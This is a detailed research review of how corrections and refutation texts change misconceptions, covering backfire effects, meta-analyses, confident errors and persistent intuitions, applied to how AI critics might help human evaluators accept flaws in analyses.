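Some reported backfires were probably measurement errors. Someone who gives a claim little thought may rate it 2 out of 10 one day and 4 out of 10 three weeks later, and a researcher who corrected the claim in between may conclude that the correction backfired. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, that tested for this. Participants rated 21 false claims. Some were socially important, such as that the gender pay gap comes from paying women less for the same job, and others were trivial, such as that the British spread Marmite is mostly meat. About half the participants then read a short refutation of each claim.

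Three weeks later, people who had read corrections had moved further towards the truth than the others, and no claim backfired more often with a correction than without one. Apparent backfires were most common for claims on which people's ratings were unstable even without a correction (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73). How strongly people had originally believed a claim made no detectable difference to how often it backfired. This is reassuring for a critic who has to contradict something an evaluator is sure of.

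A critic usually doesn't know what the evaluator believes, so it might also name a misconception to someone who never had it. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested a similar case in three experiments with 1,156 people. In one story, some readers saw a team's chairman deny that a footballer was absent because of a failed drug test, though they had seen no earlier mention of a drug test. Such denials didn't make readers rely more on the false explanation, either immediately or a week later. When the researchers chose stories that would make readers doubt the correction, the results were mixed, and a backfire remained possible. An evaluator who distrusts AI critics may resemble those doubting readers, and may take the remark that many people hold a belief as a sign that it is partly true.

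Corrections that do no harm might still do little good. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies of attempts to correct false beliefs about science and found an average benefit of only 0.11 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to a mistake in the meta-analysis's method, which averaged two different kinds of effect together.

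### Single facts and systems of belief

Researchers who expect misconceptions to resist explanation can accept most of these findings, because they already grant that isolated false beliefs are easy to correct. In Butterfield and Metcalfe's 2006 experiments, every correct answer was one word. Someone who thinks that Toronto is the capital of Canada can learn that it is Ottawa without having to change anything else they know about Canada. KReC has a similar limit, since Butterfuss and Kendeou define a misconception as an individual belief and distinguish revising one from conceptual change.

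The quizzes also don't require understanding. People answered the same questions again a few minutes later, so they could correct the error just by remembering the word "basalt." An evaluator could likewise remember that a critic objected to one filter and still approve the next one with the same flaw.

People taking a quiz also have little reason to doubt the answers on the screen, but an evaluator has to decide whether the critic is right. A few experiments come closer to the evaluator's situation, including one in *Memory and truth* that gave people false feedback on answers they had got right.

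Familiarity may also limit the result. Butterfield and Metcalfe cite a study in which people were more likely to find the correct answer familiar after a confident error than after a hesitant one. An evaluator who has half forgotten what they learned about selection bias could be in the same position, and a critique might only need to remind them. An evaluator who never learned what a collider is would have to learn it from the critique while giving up a rule that contradicts it.

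## How much refutation texts and dialogue achieve

If naming a misconception helps, people who read a refutation text should learn more than people who read an explanation of the same idea that leaves the mistake out. Researchers have tested this dozens of times, mostly with college students, and two teams have averaged the results in meta-analyses. They report an effect size, *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how far scores typically lie from their group's average.

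### Two meta-analyses of refutation texts

Danielson and colleagues carried out the larger one. They screened 7,741 reports and kept 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished, with 10,265 participants. Every study compared a refutation text with another text on the same scientific content, such as a textbook passage or a persuasive essay. People who read the refutation text scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on tests of accurate beliefs (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.47). They also endorsed fewer misconceptions, scoring 0.38 standard deviations lower on tests of inaccurate beliefs, though only ten studies measured this. The seven studies that measured attitudes and the seven that measured emotions showed no reliable difference.

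Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, used narrower criteria, including only publicly available studies that tested factual knowledge. When a study tested people more than once, they used the latest test. The average effect across 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants was 0.41. The two results agree closely, but both teams drew on the same body of research, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

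Extra reading time probably doesn't explain the gain from refutation texts, though they are often longer than the texts they are compared with. Schroeder and Kucera found an average gain of 0.45 in the 18 comparisons where the two texts differed in length by less than 10%. Better writing doesn't seem to explain the gain either. Danielson and colleagues used software to score how cohesive, concrete and story-like the texts were, and differences in these scores didn't predict the size of the gain.

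### What a gain of 0.37 means

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.37 means the average reader of a refutation text scores higher than about 64% of the people who read the ordinary text, compared with 50% if the refutation text had no advantage. A randomly chosen reader of the refutation text would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the ordinary text about 60% of the time.

The comparison groups also read a text that explained the correct idea, so the effect size of 0.37 doesn't include whatever they learned from it. For someone designing critiques, 0.37 is an estimate of how much sentences about the misconception might add to a critique that already explains the flaw properly. Many critiques don't explain the flaw properly, and adding an explanation to those could matter more than adding a refutation.

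The effect size also doesn't measure how many readers still hold the misconception. Suppose an evaluator can confirm a flaw only if their understanding passes some threshold. The table shows how a gain of 0.37 would change the share who pass, again assuming bell-shaped scores.

| Share who pass after an ordinary explanation | Share who pass after a refutation text |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 64% |
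| 90% | 95% |

All three rows have the same effect size. In the first row, naming the misconception nearly doubles the number of evaluators who can confirm the flaw, yet more than four in five still can't. To find out which row describes a particular flaw, one would have to count the evaluators who still approve the work after reading the critique.

### How much the results vary

A confidence interval describes the average of many texts, but anyone writing a new text also needs to know how far a single result can fall from that average. Danielson and colleagues therefore give a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study of the same kind would probably lie, of −0.53 to 1.26. At the bottom of the range, the average reader of the refutation text would score above only about 30% of those who read the ordinary text, and at the top above about 90%. If the effects follow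 a bell curve, roughly one new refutation text in five would teach people less than the ordinary text. In those cases the writer would have done better to leave the misconception out, though this wouldn't be a backfire, because people could still learn something from both texts.

Danielson and colleagues tested 26 features that might explain the variation in how well refutation texts work, including the subject, the reader's education, the type of test and the delay before it. None did, so these features don't help predict which texts will fail. The team concludes that refutation texts consistently beat other texts across people, topics and settings, and suggests that the format itself produces the benefit through co-activation.

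The prediction interval is too wide for that conclusion. The effects vary a good deal, and the 26 features don't explain why. Some of the comparisons also rest on very few studies. For example, four studies took place outside any course and without supervision, which is how many online evaluators work. Danielson and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 in these studies when they compared scores after reading, and 0.58 when they compared the change from before reading to after, again in four studies. The first is not distinguishable from zero and the second is well above average, so these studies can't show whether working alone matters.

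One of the 26 features was whether a study had excluded people whose beliefs were already accurate. If a refutation works by bringing a misconception to mind, it should help most when the reader has the misconception, so Danielson and colleagues predicted larger gains in studies that had done so. The gains were about the same, at 0.37 in those studies and 0.42 in the rest. Schroeder and Kucera planned a similar analysis but dropped it because few studies reported how many readers had the misconception, and those that did used different measures. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether confident misconceptions respond to refutation texts as well as mere gaps in knowledge do.

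### Narrow topics, pretests and small studies

In a 2021 critical review, Zengilowski and colleagues argued that the research covers too few subjects. Newtonian physics, genetically modified food, evolution, energy, the seasons and vaccines accounted for nearly half of the articles they reviewed. Many studies also compare just one refutation text with one ordinary text, so a good result may reflect the quality of that text. Danielson and colleagues reply that the gain did not differ reliably between physics (0.54), the earth sciences (0.40), the life sciences (0.43) and the social sciences (0.34), or between controversial and uncontroversial topics.

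This answers the objection for school science but not for much of the work people ask AI systems to do. Only five of Schroeder and Kucera's comparisons concerned mathematics, and their average gain was 0.32. We can't tell from these averages how well a refutation would work on a false belief about bias in a dataset.

Broad subject headings also group systems of ideas with isolated false beliefs, such as Schroeder and Kucera's example that the peregrine falcon is still on the US government's list of endangered species. Both teams acknowledge that they did not analyse these kinds of belief separately.

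Zengilowski and colleagues also worried about pretests. Most researchers test people's beliefs before they read anything, and only 14% of the reviewed articles described studies without such a test. A question about a misconception may bring it to mind, just as a refutation does. People who then read the ordinary text would get part of the benefit of a refutation, and the experiment would underestimate what refutations add. But the pretest might instead prepare people to notice the contradiction in the refutation, in which case the experiment would overestimate what refutations add.

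Danielson and colleagues respond by calculating the average in two ways, from scores after reading and from the change between the two tests. The results were almost identical, at 0.37 and 0.36. This is a weak test of the objection, because at least 98 of the 222 effects in the first calculation came from studies that also gave a pretest. Danielson and colleagues describe a better test by Jin and colleagues, in which only some of the people reading each text took a pretest. Those who took it did better, but refutation texts still beat ordinary texts. If a pretest also helps evaluators, asking them about the underlying idea before they read the critique might make the critique more effective as well as diagnose a misconception.

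The most serious doubt is that a literature made up of small studies can exaggerate an effect. A small study produces a statistically significant result only if the effect it measures is large, and researchers and journals are more likely to publish significant results. Schroeder and Kucera found an average effect of 0.45 in 36 comparisons from journal articles, but 0.11 in six from dissertations and theses, which students usually have to submit whatever they find. They then applied a standard correction that estimates missing studies. It added ten, and the overall average fell from 0.41 to 0.28. They consider this a modest change that does not alter their conclusion.

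Danielson and colleagues have better evidence against the objection, since they searched for unpublished work. The unpublished studies showed an average gain of 0.31, compared with 0.39 for published ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Other checks also showed little sign of missing studies. Read cautiously, the two meta-analyses suggest that a refutation adds 0.3 to 0.4 to the gain from an ordinary explanation, though the true figure could be a little lower.

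### Other ways of teaching against a misconception

Some reviews of other teaching methods report much larger effects. *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education*, a meta-analysis of 218 studies with 18,051 students, reports an average effect size of 1.10, which would put the average student above about 86% of the comparison group. It covers three strategies, called cognitive conflict, cognitive bridging and ontological category shift, which correspond roughly to the accounts of Posner and colleagues, diSessa and Chi.

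The effect of these strategies is three times that of refutation texts, but small studies may account for much of it. *Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology* (Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik, 2023) combined 33 studies in which biology students received either teaching designed to correct misconceptions or traditional teaching. The average effect was 0.75, but it depended heavily on how many students took part.

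| Students in the study | Number of studies | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 | 10 | 1.10 |
| 61 to 120 | 15 | 0.75 |
| More than 120 | 8 | 0.27 |

Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues found clear signs of publication bias and think the true average is somewhat lower than 0.75. The 218 studies behind the figure of 1.10 averaged about 83 students each, so this bias could easily affect them too.

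The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. In the biology review, refutation texts had an average effect of 0.81, more than double the figure from Danielson and colleagues. But students in the biology studies usually read the text and then discussed it with a teacher, and the review compared them with students who had ordinary lessons. The 0.81 therefore reflects the text, the discussion and any other differences between the two kinds of lesson.

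The review also gives some support to Chi's view that certain ideas are harder to correct than others. The average effect was 1.68 for the circulation of the blood, 0.70 for evolution and 0.51 for photosynthesis. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues suggest that circulation is easier because it follows clear steps in a clear direction, while evolution happens to a population, not to individual organisms. The evaluator's problem with the patient records looks more like evolution, since a correlation exists only across a group of patients. However, the figure for circulation comes from only three studies.

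Simulations and games did worst, with an average effect of 0.53 across three studies, which is not distinguishable from zero. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues think this may be because simulations and games leave students to notice for themselves that the results contradict their beliefs. Letting an evaluator rerun an analysis with no commentary has the same weakness. One study in the review tested a refutation text that didn't explicitly contrast the misconception with the scientific idea, and it did not produce conceptual change.

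Many of the 96 studies in the wider review would be weak evidence about conceptual change even if they were larger. Nearly half had no control group, and about 39% measured only whether students had added to their knowledge, not whether they had reorganised it. This distinction is hard to apply. When two of the reviewers independently classified ten papers, they at first agreed on it only 68.5% of the time.

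Combining refutation with analogy may work better than using either alone. Skopeliti, Kyriakopoulou and Androutsopoulou (2025), in *Changing Pre-Service Teachers' Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning*, randomly assigned 160 trainee teachers in Greece to read one of four texts about classrooms in which pupils set their own goals and monitor their own progress. Each text either refuted common beliefs or only explained the approach, with or without analogies. The refutation with an analogy reduced contradictions among the trainees' beliefs the most. Analogies in this kind of research can be drawn from everyday life. In an earlier study that they describe, children learned about day and night by comparing the earth to gyros meat turning on a spit, with the fire cooking only the side that faces it.

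An analogy gives the reader a familiar example of the correct idea, which a refutation alone may not do. The basketball players could be that example for the patient records. But the trainees' beliefs were about good teaching, where people can reasonably disagree, and the study measured agreement with one approach immediately after reading, so the result may not hold for technical errors.

### Adding a conversation

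Someone writing a refutation text has to guess what the reader believes, while a teacher in conversation can ask and can respond to new objections as they come up. The evaluator who concludes that the extra records were hiding a real link needs a reply to that specific idea, and the original critique may not contain one.

Danielson and colleagues excluded any study in which people took turns in a dialogue with a teacher, another student or a computer tutor, so they can't say how much conversation adds. Few studies included such dialogue, and those that did differed greatly from one another. The team recommends using refutation texts to start a discussion once a teacher has found a misconception, and says that enough studies exist for a separate analysis of methods that go beyond text. Until someone completes that analysis, the best available average for refutation comes from studies of people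 reading alone.

Language models have made individual conversations much cheaper, and researchers have tested whether such conversations can change beliefs that many people thought were beyond correction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read these answers and argued against the theory in a three-round written conversation. The control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average among those who discussed it. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, so most still thought the theory was more likely true than false.

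*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 955 people each had a conversation with an AI about either a conspiracy theory or an unfounded belief that involved no conspiracy. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Confidence fell for both kinds of belief, and what people were told about the speaker made no significant difference. This is encouraging for the use of AI critics, since evaluators may not discount a good argument just because an AI made it.

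These experiments can't isolate the effect of conversation. The control group in the 2024 study received no explanation, so the 20% combines the effects of hearing the evidence and being able to reply. The study is therefore not comparable with the meta-analyses of refutation texts, in which both groups read an explanation. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to give some people the model's best arguments as a written text and let others discuss the same points with it.

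Conspiracy beliefs also differ from the evaluator's misconception. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory usually has particular pieces of evidence in mind, which a knowledgeable model can rebut one by one. The evaluator of the patient records already has the facts and needs an idea that changes what they mean. Conversation may well be a good way to teach that idea, but its success with conspiracy theories is only indirect evidence of this.

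Direct evidence from professional training is scarce. In *Implementing Large Language Models to Support Misconception-Based Collaborative Learning*, Cheah, Shorey and colleagues (2026) say there is limited research on using language models to teach health care students about misconceptions, and propose a method without testing it. Teachers would ask a model for misconceptions their students are likely to have. When the team asked GPT-4o about a measure of how the liver removes drugs, it suggested that students might confuse the fraction of a drug that the liver removes in one pass with the volume of blood it clears, and explained why the two differ. Students could also talk to a model playing a junior trainee and correct the mistakes that its questions bring out.

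An AI critic could use the same ability to guess which misconception might stop an evaluator from accepting a flaw, and then address it. Cheah and colleagues caution that the misconceptions a model suggests may not be the ones a particular group of students has, so a critic should ask what the evaluator believes before refuting anything. They also warn that a model can mislead students by giving false answers in an easy conversational style. Their safeguard is to have students discuss the model's claims with one another and then with a teacher, which an evaluator working alone can't do.

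## Whether confidence makes a misconception harder to correct

Conceptual change researchers generally expect confident misconceptions to resist correction, but in trivia quizzes people correct their confident errors more often than their hesitant ones. Three studies tested whether this also happens with common misconceptions about science and everyday life. In each, people answered questions, rated how sure they were, read corrections and took another test. Confident errors were usually harder to correct than hesitant ones, though a good explanation sometimes removed most of the difference.

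### Three studies of confident and hesitant errors

*Refutations in science texts lead to hypercorrection of misconceptions* (van Loon, Dunlosky and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 114 eighth graders at a Dutch secondary school. The pupils judged 16 statements true or false, such as that the brightest stars are the largest, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. Half then read 16 short texts that gave the correct information, and the other half read refutation versions of the same texts. A week later, the pupils judged the statements again and answered open questions on the same topics, such as why some stars are brighter than others.

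In *Belief in Corrective Feedback for Common Misconceptions* (2017), Rich, Van Loon and colleagues ran two experiments with 62 and 48 students at an American university. The students judged 30 statements, for example that the colour red enrages bulls, and then learned which of their answers were wrong. Some were told only this, while others also read up to three sentences of explanation. For the bull statement, the explanation was that bulls can't see red and charge because they see the matador as a threat. Everyone judged the statements again a week later.

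Versteeg and colleagues tested 161 first-year medical students on flow, pressure and resistance in blood vessels. In one session, the students answered four questions, read either ordinary explanations or refutation texts, and then answered four new questions that required the same ideas.

The Dutch pupils and the medical students all read the correct information, but only some also read a statement of the misconception. The American students all learned which answers were wrong, but only some learned why. The table shows the share of wrong answers that people corrected on the later test.

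| Study and test | What people read | Hesitant errors corrected | Confident errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Loon and colleagues, true/false | Ordinary text | 92% | 64% |
| | Refutation text | 92% | 88% |
| van Loon and colleagues, open questions | Ordinary text | 73% | 48% |
| | Refutation text | 77% | 58% |
| Rich and colleagues, first experiment | Verdict only | 54% | 31% |
| | Verdict and explanation | 75% | 71% |
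| Rich and colleagues, second experiment | Verdict only | 45% | 31% |
| | Verdict and explanation | 58% | 65% |
| Versteeg and colleagues, new problems | Ordinary text | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| | Refutation text | 61.0% | 35.8% |

(The abstract by Versteeg and colleagues gives 61.4% for hesitant errors, slightly different from the figure in their results section.) The teams defined confidence differently, as a rating of 80% or more for the Dutch pupils, a rating well above average for the American students, and 4 or 5 out of 5 for the medical students.

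In nine of the ten rows, people corrected a smaller share of their confident errors than of their hesitant ones, the reverse of the trivia result. Van Loon and colleagues use "hypercorrection" in the title of their Dutch study, but they mean a narrower finding, that the refutation helped with confident errors but not with hesitant ones. They acknowledge that they did not replicate the original effect.

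That narrower finding is less secure than it looks. On the true/false test, pupils who read the ordinary text had already corrected 92% of their hesitant errors, so a refutation could add little. On the open questions, which left more room for improvement, the refutation added ten points for confident errors and four for hesitant ones, but the difference between those gains was not statistically significant. The reported statistics also imply that the analysis covered only 66 of the 114 pupils, presumably those who had made both kinds of error.

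Rich and colleagues found that explaining the correct answer raised the correction of confident errors by 40 points in one experiment and 34 in the other, compared with 21 and 13 points for hesitant errors. Among students who were told only whether their answers were right, the hesitant ones did about as well as guessing, which gives the right answer half the time on a true/false test. The confident ones did much worse, and in 69% of cases they repeated an answer that they had learned was wrong a week earlier.

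Among the medical students, naming the misconception made no detectable difference. Average scores rose from 36% to 59% with refutation texts and from 34% to 57% with ordinary ones.

### Why people reject a correction

A student who is told only that red doesn't enrage bulls may not believe it. Rich and colleagues asked students to rate their belief in each correction from 0 to 100. When students were told only that they were wrong, the average rating was 49 in the first experiment and 48 in the second. Students who had been more confident in a wrong answer tended to believe the correction less (correlations of −0.23 and −0.36).

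Students who doubted a correction were also less likely to learn it. In the first experiment, each standard deviation of extra belief raised the odds of a correct answer a week later by 39%. Rich and colleagues therefore describe belief in feedback as a mediator, meaning that confidence lowers belief in the correction, which makes the error more likely to persist. Explanations increased belief. Students who read one rated their belief at 68, and the gain was largest for the corrections that other students had found hardest to believe.

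In the second experiment, students rated how much they believed the verdict before they saw any explanation. This belief strongly predicted who would answer correctly a week later among students who never received an explanation, but not among those who did, which suggests that the explanation had made up for their doubts. Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by almost seven among students who had doubted the verdict, but the benefit among those who had believed it was too small to distinguish from chance.

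Students' belief in a correction probably doesn't fully explain whether they correct their errors. In Rich and colleagues' first experiment, explanations still helped after the researchers adjusted for belief. In the second, how much students believed the explanation did not reliably predict whether they did so. The researchers also did not assign students to believe or doubt a correction, so students who had half heard the right answer before might have found the correction easier both to believe and to remember.

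A critique can fail in the same way. If a critic writes only that the filter in the patient records biases the result, an evaluator who is sure that filters reduce bias is given no reason to accept the claim. The critic would have to show how dropping 100 patients produces the link.

Confidence could make a misconception easier to correct because people are more surprised to learn they were wrong, as Butterfield and Metcalfe argued for trivia. Van Loon and colleagues offer the same explanation for the benefit of refutations but did not measure surprise. Mason and Geller (2025) measured it in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, where 95 undergraduates read texts about six science misconceptions and rated how surprising each one was on a five-point scale. Among students who had held the misconception, each extra point of surprise nearly tripled the odds of giving it up on a test straight afterwards.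 Refutation texts were more surprising than ordinary ones, which accounted for part of their advantage. The students also rated their confusion, but those ratings had no predictive value.

Confidence may therefore have two opposing effects, making a correction both more surprising and harder to believe. On this view, a correction without an explanation leaves the disbelief in place, while an explanation can remove it so that the surprise can help people learn. The results from Rich and colleagues fit this account, but it is conjecture, because none of these experiments measured surprise and belief together.

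### Why trivia gives a different result

Van Loon and colleagues suggest that they did not find the trivia pattern because of the timing and form of their feedback. In trivia experiments, people see the correct answer immediately and only after a mistake, whereas the Dutch pupils had to find the corrections in texts on all 16 topics, including those they had got right. Versteeg and colleagues make the same point about their medical students.

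This is unlikely to be the main reason. Rich and colleagues told students directly which answers were wrong, and students who saw only that verdict still corrected their confident errors less often. Delay doesn't seem to matter much either. In *Prior knowledge is more predictive of error correction than subjective confidence*, Sitzman, Rhodes and Tauber (2013) gave people the answers to general-knowledge questions either at once or after a wait, which was about 6 minutes in some experiments and 25 in another. People corrected confident errors more often in every case, even though they remembered their confidence less well after the longer wait. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week* reports the same pattern when the second test came a week later.

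Familiarity is a better explanation, since people who make confident errors in trivia often partly know the answer already. When Sitzman and colleagues measured people's knowledge of each subject separately from their confidence, that knowledge predicted which errors they would correct, and confidence added little to the prediction.

Rich and colleagues speculate that people also accept trivia corrections without needing a reason. Someone who learns that Canberra, not Sydney, is the capital of Australia has no grounds for arguing, but a parent who has watched children run wild at birthday parties has what feels like evidence that sugar makes them hyperactive. If they are right, the evaluator of the patient records is more like the parent, having seen many analyses improve after someone removed unsuitable data.

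### Why naming the misconception helped only some people

The refutation texts helped the Dutch pupils with their confident errors but gave the medical students no extra benefit. Several differences between the studies could explain this, but direct evidence supports only one of these explanations.

The results may depend on the kind of test. The same pupils, after reading the same texts, gained 24 points on true/false statements but only 10 on open questions. Van Loon and colleagues distinguish between learning that an old belief is wrong and learning what is right instead. Rejecting a familiar false statement requires only the first. The medical students had to apply the correct idea to a new problem and pick the reason for it, and the refutation did not improve their results. The decline in gains across the three tests is suggestive, although the medical students were different people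 tested on a different subject.

Lithander, Geraci and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of test more directly in *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students’ and Teachers’ Later Reasoning*. They corrected myths about learning, such as the idea that people learn best in a preferred style, and then asked people to judge both statements of the myths and stories that relied on them. In one story, a student who considers himself a kinaesthetic learner decides to move around and chew gum while reading. Among 110 university students, those who received corrections judged both the statements and the stories better a week later than those who received no feedback. Among 104 teachers, an explanation improved judgments of the statements but not of the stories. So people can reject a false rule in writing and still accept a decision based on it. An evaluator who agrees that filtering can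 cause bias may still approve the next biased filter.

Versteeg and colleagues suspect that the subject matter was responsible. Citing Chi, they argue that beliefs about blood flow belong to a larger model of cause and effect, so a text refuting one idea may leave the model intact. Most of the Dutch pupils' misconceptions were about single facts, such as the belief that camels store water in their humps. The explanation is plausible but remains conjecture, because neither team compared the two kinds of belief. It also can't explain why confidence was a handicap, since pupils who read ordinary texts had trouble correcting confident errors about camels and stars too.

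Differences between the students may also have mattered. The medical students had attended a lecture on these concepts a few days earlier and had instructions to study them in a textbook. Errors that remain after a lecture and a textbook may be harder to correct than errors nobody has yet tried to correct, and many evaluators' misconceptions will have remained after some training. This too is conjecture, because no one gave the same texts to both groups. Danielson and colleagues found that neither readers' level of education nor the type of test changed the average advantage of refutation texts, but their averages don't separate confident readers from hesitant ones, so they can't rule out either explanation.

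Scoring is a less likely explanation. Versteeg and colleagues required the right reason as well as the right answer, so students could not earn credit by guessing yes or no, and those who gave the right answer for a wrong reason counted as mistaken from the start. Strict scoring would probably lower correction rates after both kinds of text, but it is harder to see why it would remove the difference between them, unless refutations mainly teach people which answer to reject.

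The refutation may also have addressed a misconception that some students did not hold. Versteeg and colleagues point out that their texts covered only one common misconception per question, although students could have had others. The Dutch pupils, by contrast, read a refutation of the exact statement they had endorsed. Nobody has tested this explanation by matching refutations to individual medical students' errors.

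### What an evaluator's confidence predicts

Suppose the evaluator of the patient records is 90% sure that dropping records can't create a link between two conditions. The critic knows this is wrong, and can infer from the high rating that the evaluator will probably doubt a bare objection and that an explanation will probably make more difference to them than to a hesitant colleague. The evaluator may still be open to persuasion. In the experiments by Rich and colleagues, students who read explanations corrected 71% and 65% of their confident errors, though the medical students corrected only 36% to 40% of theirs.

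The confidence rating is much less useful to someone who doesn't know whether the evaluator is right. Koriat (2018) reports that on questions most people get wrong, greater confidence goes with a greater chance of error. Deep flaws that rest on popular misconceptions raise questions of this kind. Students in Rich and colleagues' experiments at first got only about 35% of the statements right, worse than guessing, and their average confidence in their wrong answers was around 60 out of 100. An oversight scheme that gave extra weight to its most confident evaluators could do worse on such flaws than one that counted everyone equally.

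Confidence is somewhat more informative after a critique than before it, but not enough to rely on. After reading their texts, the medical students rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5 for right answers and 3.1 for wrong ones, a wider gap than before. The Dutch pupils judged their own learning poorly. They predicted a score of about 54% on true/false topics where their misconception turned out to have survived, and about 60% on topics they got right. When they could choose texts to reread, they picked only a third of those they still needed. An evaluator who says that a critique was convincing may also be misjudging what they learned, and testing them on a new case with the same flaw would be a better check than asking them.

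The same confidence rating can also come from different kinds of certainty. In *Updating false beliefs* (Olcaysoy Okten, Huang and Oettingen, 2022), 235 American adults judged statements that included 40 misconceptions and were told only whether each statement was true or false. When asked again later in the session, they corrected 65% of their errors on average. People who tended to claim knowledge of things that nobody can know corrected fewer (a correlation of −0.39), while those who claimed to know things that can be known corrected slightly more (0.18). Unwarranted certainty was only weakly related to how many misconceptions people started with (0.12), so a test of evaluators' existing knowledge would probably not reveal it. But the study measured this certainty as a general habit of mind, which may not match how sure someone is about a particular filter.

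Professional evaluators may differ from the students in most of these experiments. In research on general knowledge, confidence makes less difference to which errors older people correct. *Older adults recover more marginal knowledge and use feedback more effectively* attributes this to their correcting more of their hesitant errors, so the finding gives no reason to think that age alone makes people hold on to confident ones. Having used a belief may matter more. The teachers studied by Lithander and colleagues were less likely to give up a myth the more it had influenced their teaching, but their initial confidence in it did not predict whether they gave it up. Among students in the same research, initial confidence predicted correction in only one of two experiments, and there the more confident students did better. Someone running an oversight scheme could therefore ask evaluators how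 often they have relied on a rule in their own work, as well as how sure they are that it is true.

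## Whether a corrected belief stays corrected

An evaluator who accepts a critique may still hold the belief it corrected. Many psychologists think the old idea remains after someone learns the right one, and that the two compete. If so, the evaluator could later return to the old idea, and people who run oversight schemes need to know how soon and how often that happens.

### Old beliefs that survive learning

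Conceptual change researchers traditionally assumed that a new theory replaces the old one. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* compares this to remodelling a house, which wipes out the original layout. The opposing view is that people keep both ideas and have to suppress the old one. KReC makes a similar assumption when it describes ideas competing for activation. In Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction*, the psychologist Andrew Shtulman says scientific knowledge masks people's first intuitions without replacing them.

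Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements about science as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Science and children's early intuitions agree about half of the statements, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", and disagree about the other half, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun". If learning astronomy erased the idea that the sun moves around us, students should find the second kind no harder to judge than the first.

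Students did worse on the counterintuitive statements in all ten subjects tested. They got 90% of the intuitive statements about fractions right and 74% of the counterintuitive ones. For evolution, the figures were 72% and 47%. But 47% is about what guessing would give, so many students may never have accepted the science of evolution, and their errors can't show that a misconception survives correction. Response times for correct answers are better evidence. Students were reliably slower to answer counterintuitive statements correctly in nine of the ten subjects.

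The full study, published in 2012, tested 150 students, according to Scientific American. It covered 50 concepts and found signs of this conflict for 86% of them.

### Scientists show the same conflict

Students might be slow on counterintuitive science because they learned it less thoroughly. Professional scientists are a harder test of that explanation. In *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, Shtulman and Harrington (2016) gave the same kind of task to 48 older adults, including ten science professors. In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) tested 25 physicists on physics and biology. The table shows how much slower and less accurate people were on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones.

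| People | Statements about | Drop in accuracy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults who were not professors | Ten sciences | 20 points | 0.72 s |
| Humanities professors | Ten sciences | 13 points | 0.82 s |
| Science professors | Ten sciences | 9 points | 0.46 s |
| Physicists | Physics | 16 points | 0.64 s |
| Physicists | Biology | 13 points | 0.27 s |

Expertise helped the science professors answer correctly. They were also delayed less than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. With ten professors, only a large difference would have reached significance.

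Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, point out that scientists in such studies often answered questions outside their own field. But the physicists were tested in their own field, and they slowed down more than twice as much on physics as on biology, even though they knew physics better. Their brain scans also showed more activity in regions associated with suppressing a response when they judged counterintuitive statements. The study of physicists had no comparison group of non-physicists, so it can't show how much a doctorate reduces the conflict.

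Time pressure makes the old ideas easier to see. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations, some of which wrongly gave nature a purpose, such as that the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesise. Scientists who had to answer quickly accepted more of these than scientists with unlimited time, though they stayed accurate on control questions. The scientists accepted fewer than undergraduates and other adults did, but in a second study they did no better than humanities scholars. An evaluator working to a quota may similarly approve a filter that they would question given ten minutes to think.

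Shtulman and Young tested whether teaching could remove the conflict. They had 138 students judge statements about life and matter before and after a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two topics. The tutorial on life explained what living things have in common and refuted the idea that they must move by themselves, using algae as a counterexample. Accuracy on counterintuitive statements in the topic students had studied rose from 81% to 92%, and the gap between these and intuitive statements shrank from 10 points to 4. Students also answered faster, but they sped up no more on the topic they had studied than on the other one, so the gain in speed probably came from practice with the task. The tutorial helped students choose the scientific answer, but the intuitive one still seems to have slowed them down.

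All this evidence concerns intuitions that most people form in childhood, whereas the evaluator may have learned the mistaken rule in a course. If the rule does persist, a recently corrected evaluator is poorly placed to resist it, because the old belief has had far less time to fade than one corrected in childhood. Shtulman and Valcarcel found that accuracy dropped less in subject areas where people usually change their minds as children (19 points) than in those where they do so later or never (23 points).

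### Confident errors a week later

Butler, Fazio and Marsh studied the hypercorrection effect over time in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*. People answered general-knowledge questions about science, saw the correct answers, and then took a second test, half of them immediately and the other half a week later.

On both tests, people were more likely to correct errors they had been confident in, but they corrected fewer errors overall after a week. When they failed to correct an error, they sometimes gave the same wrong answer as before, and this was more likely if they had been confident in it.

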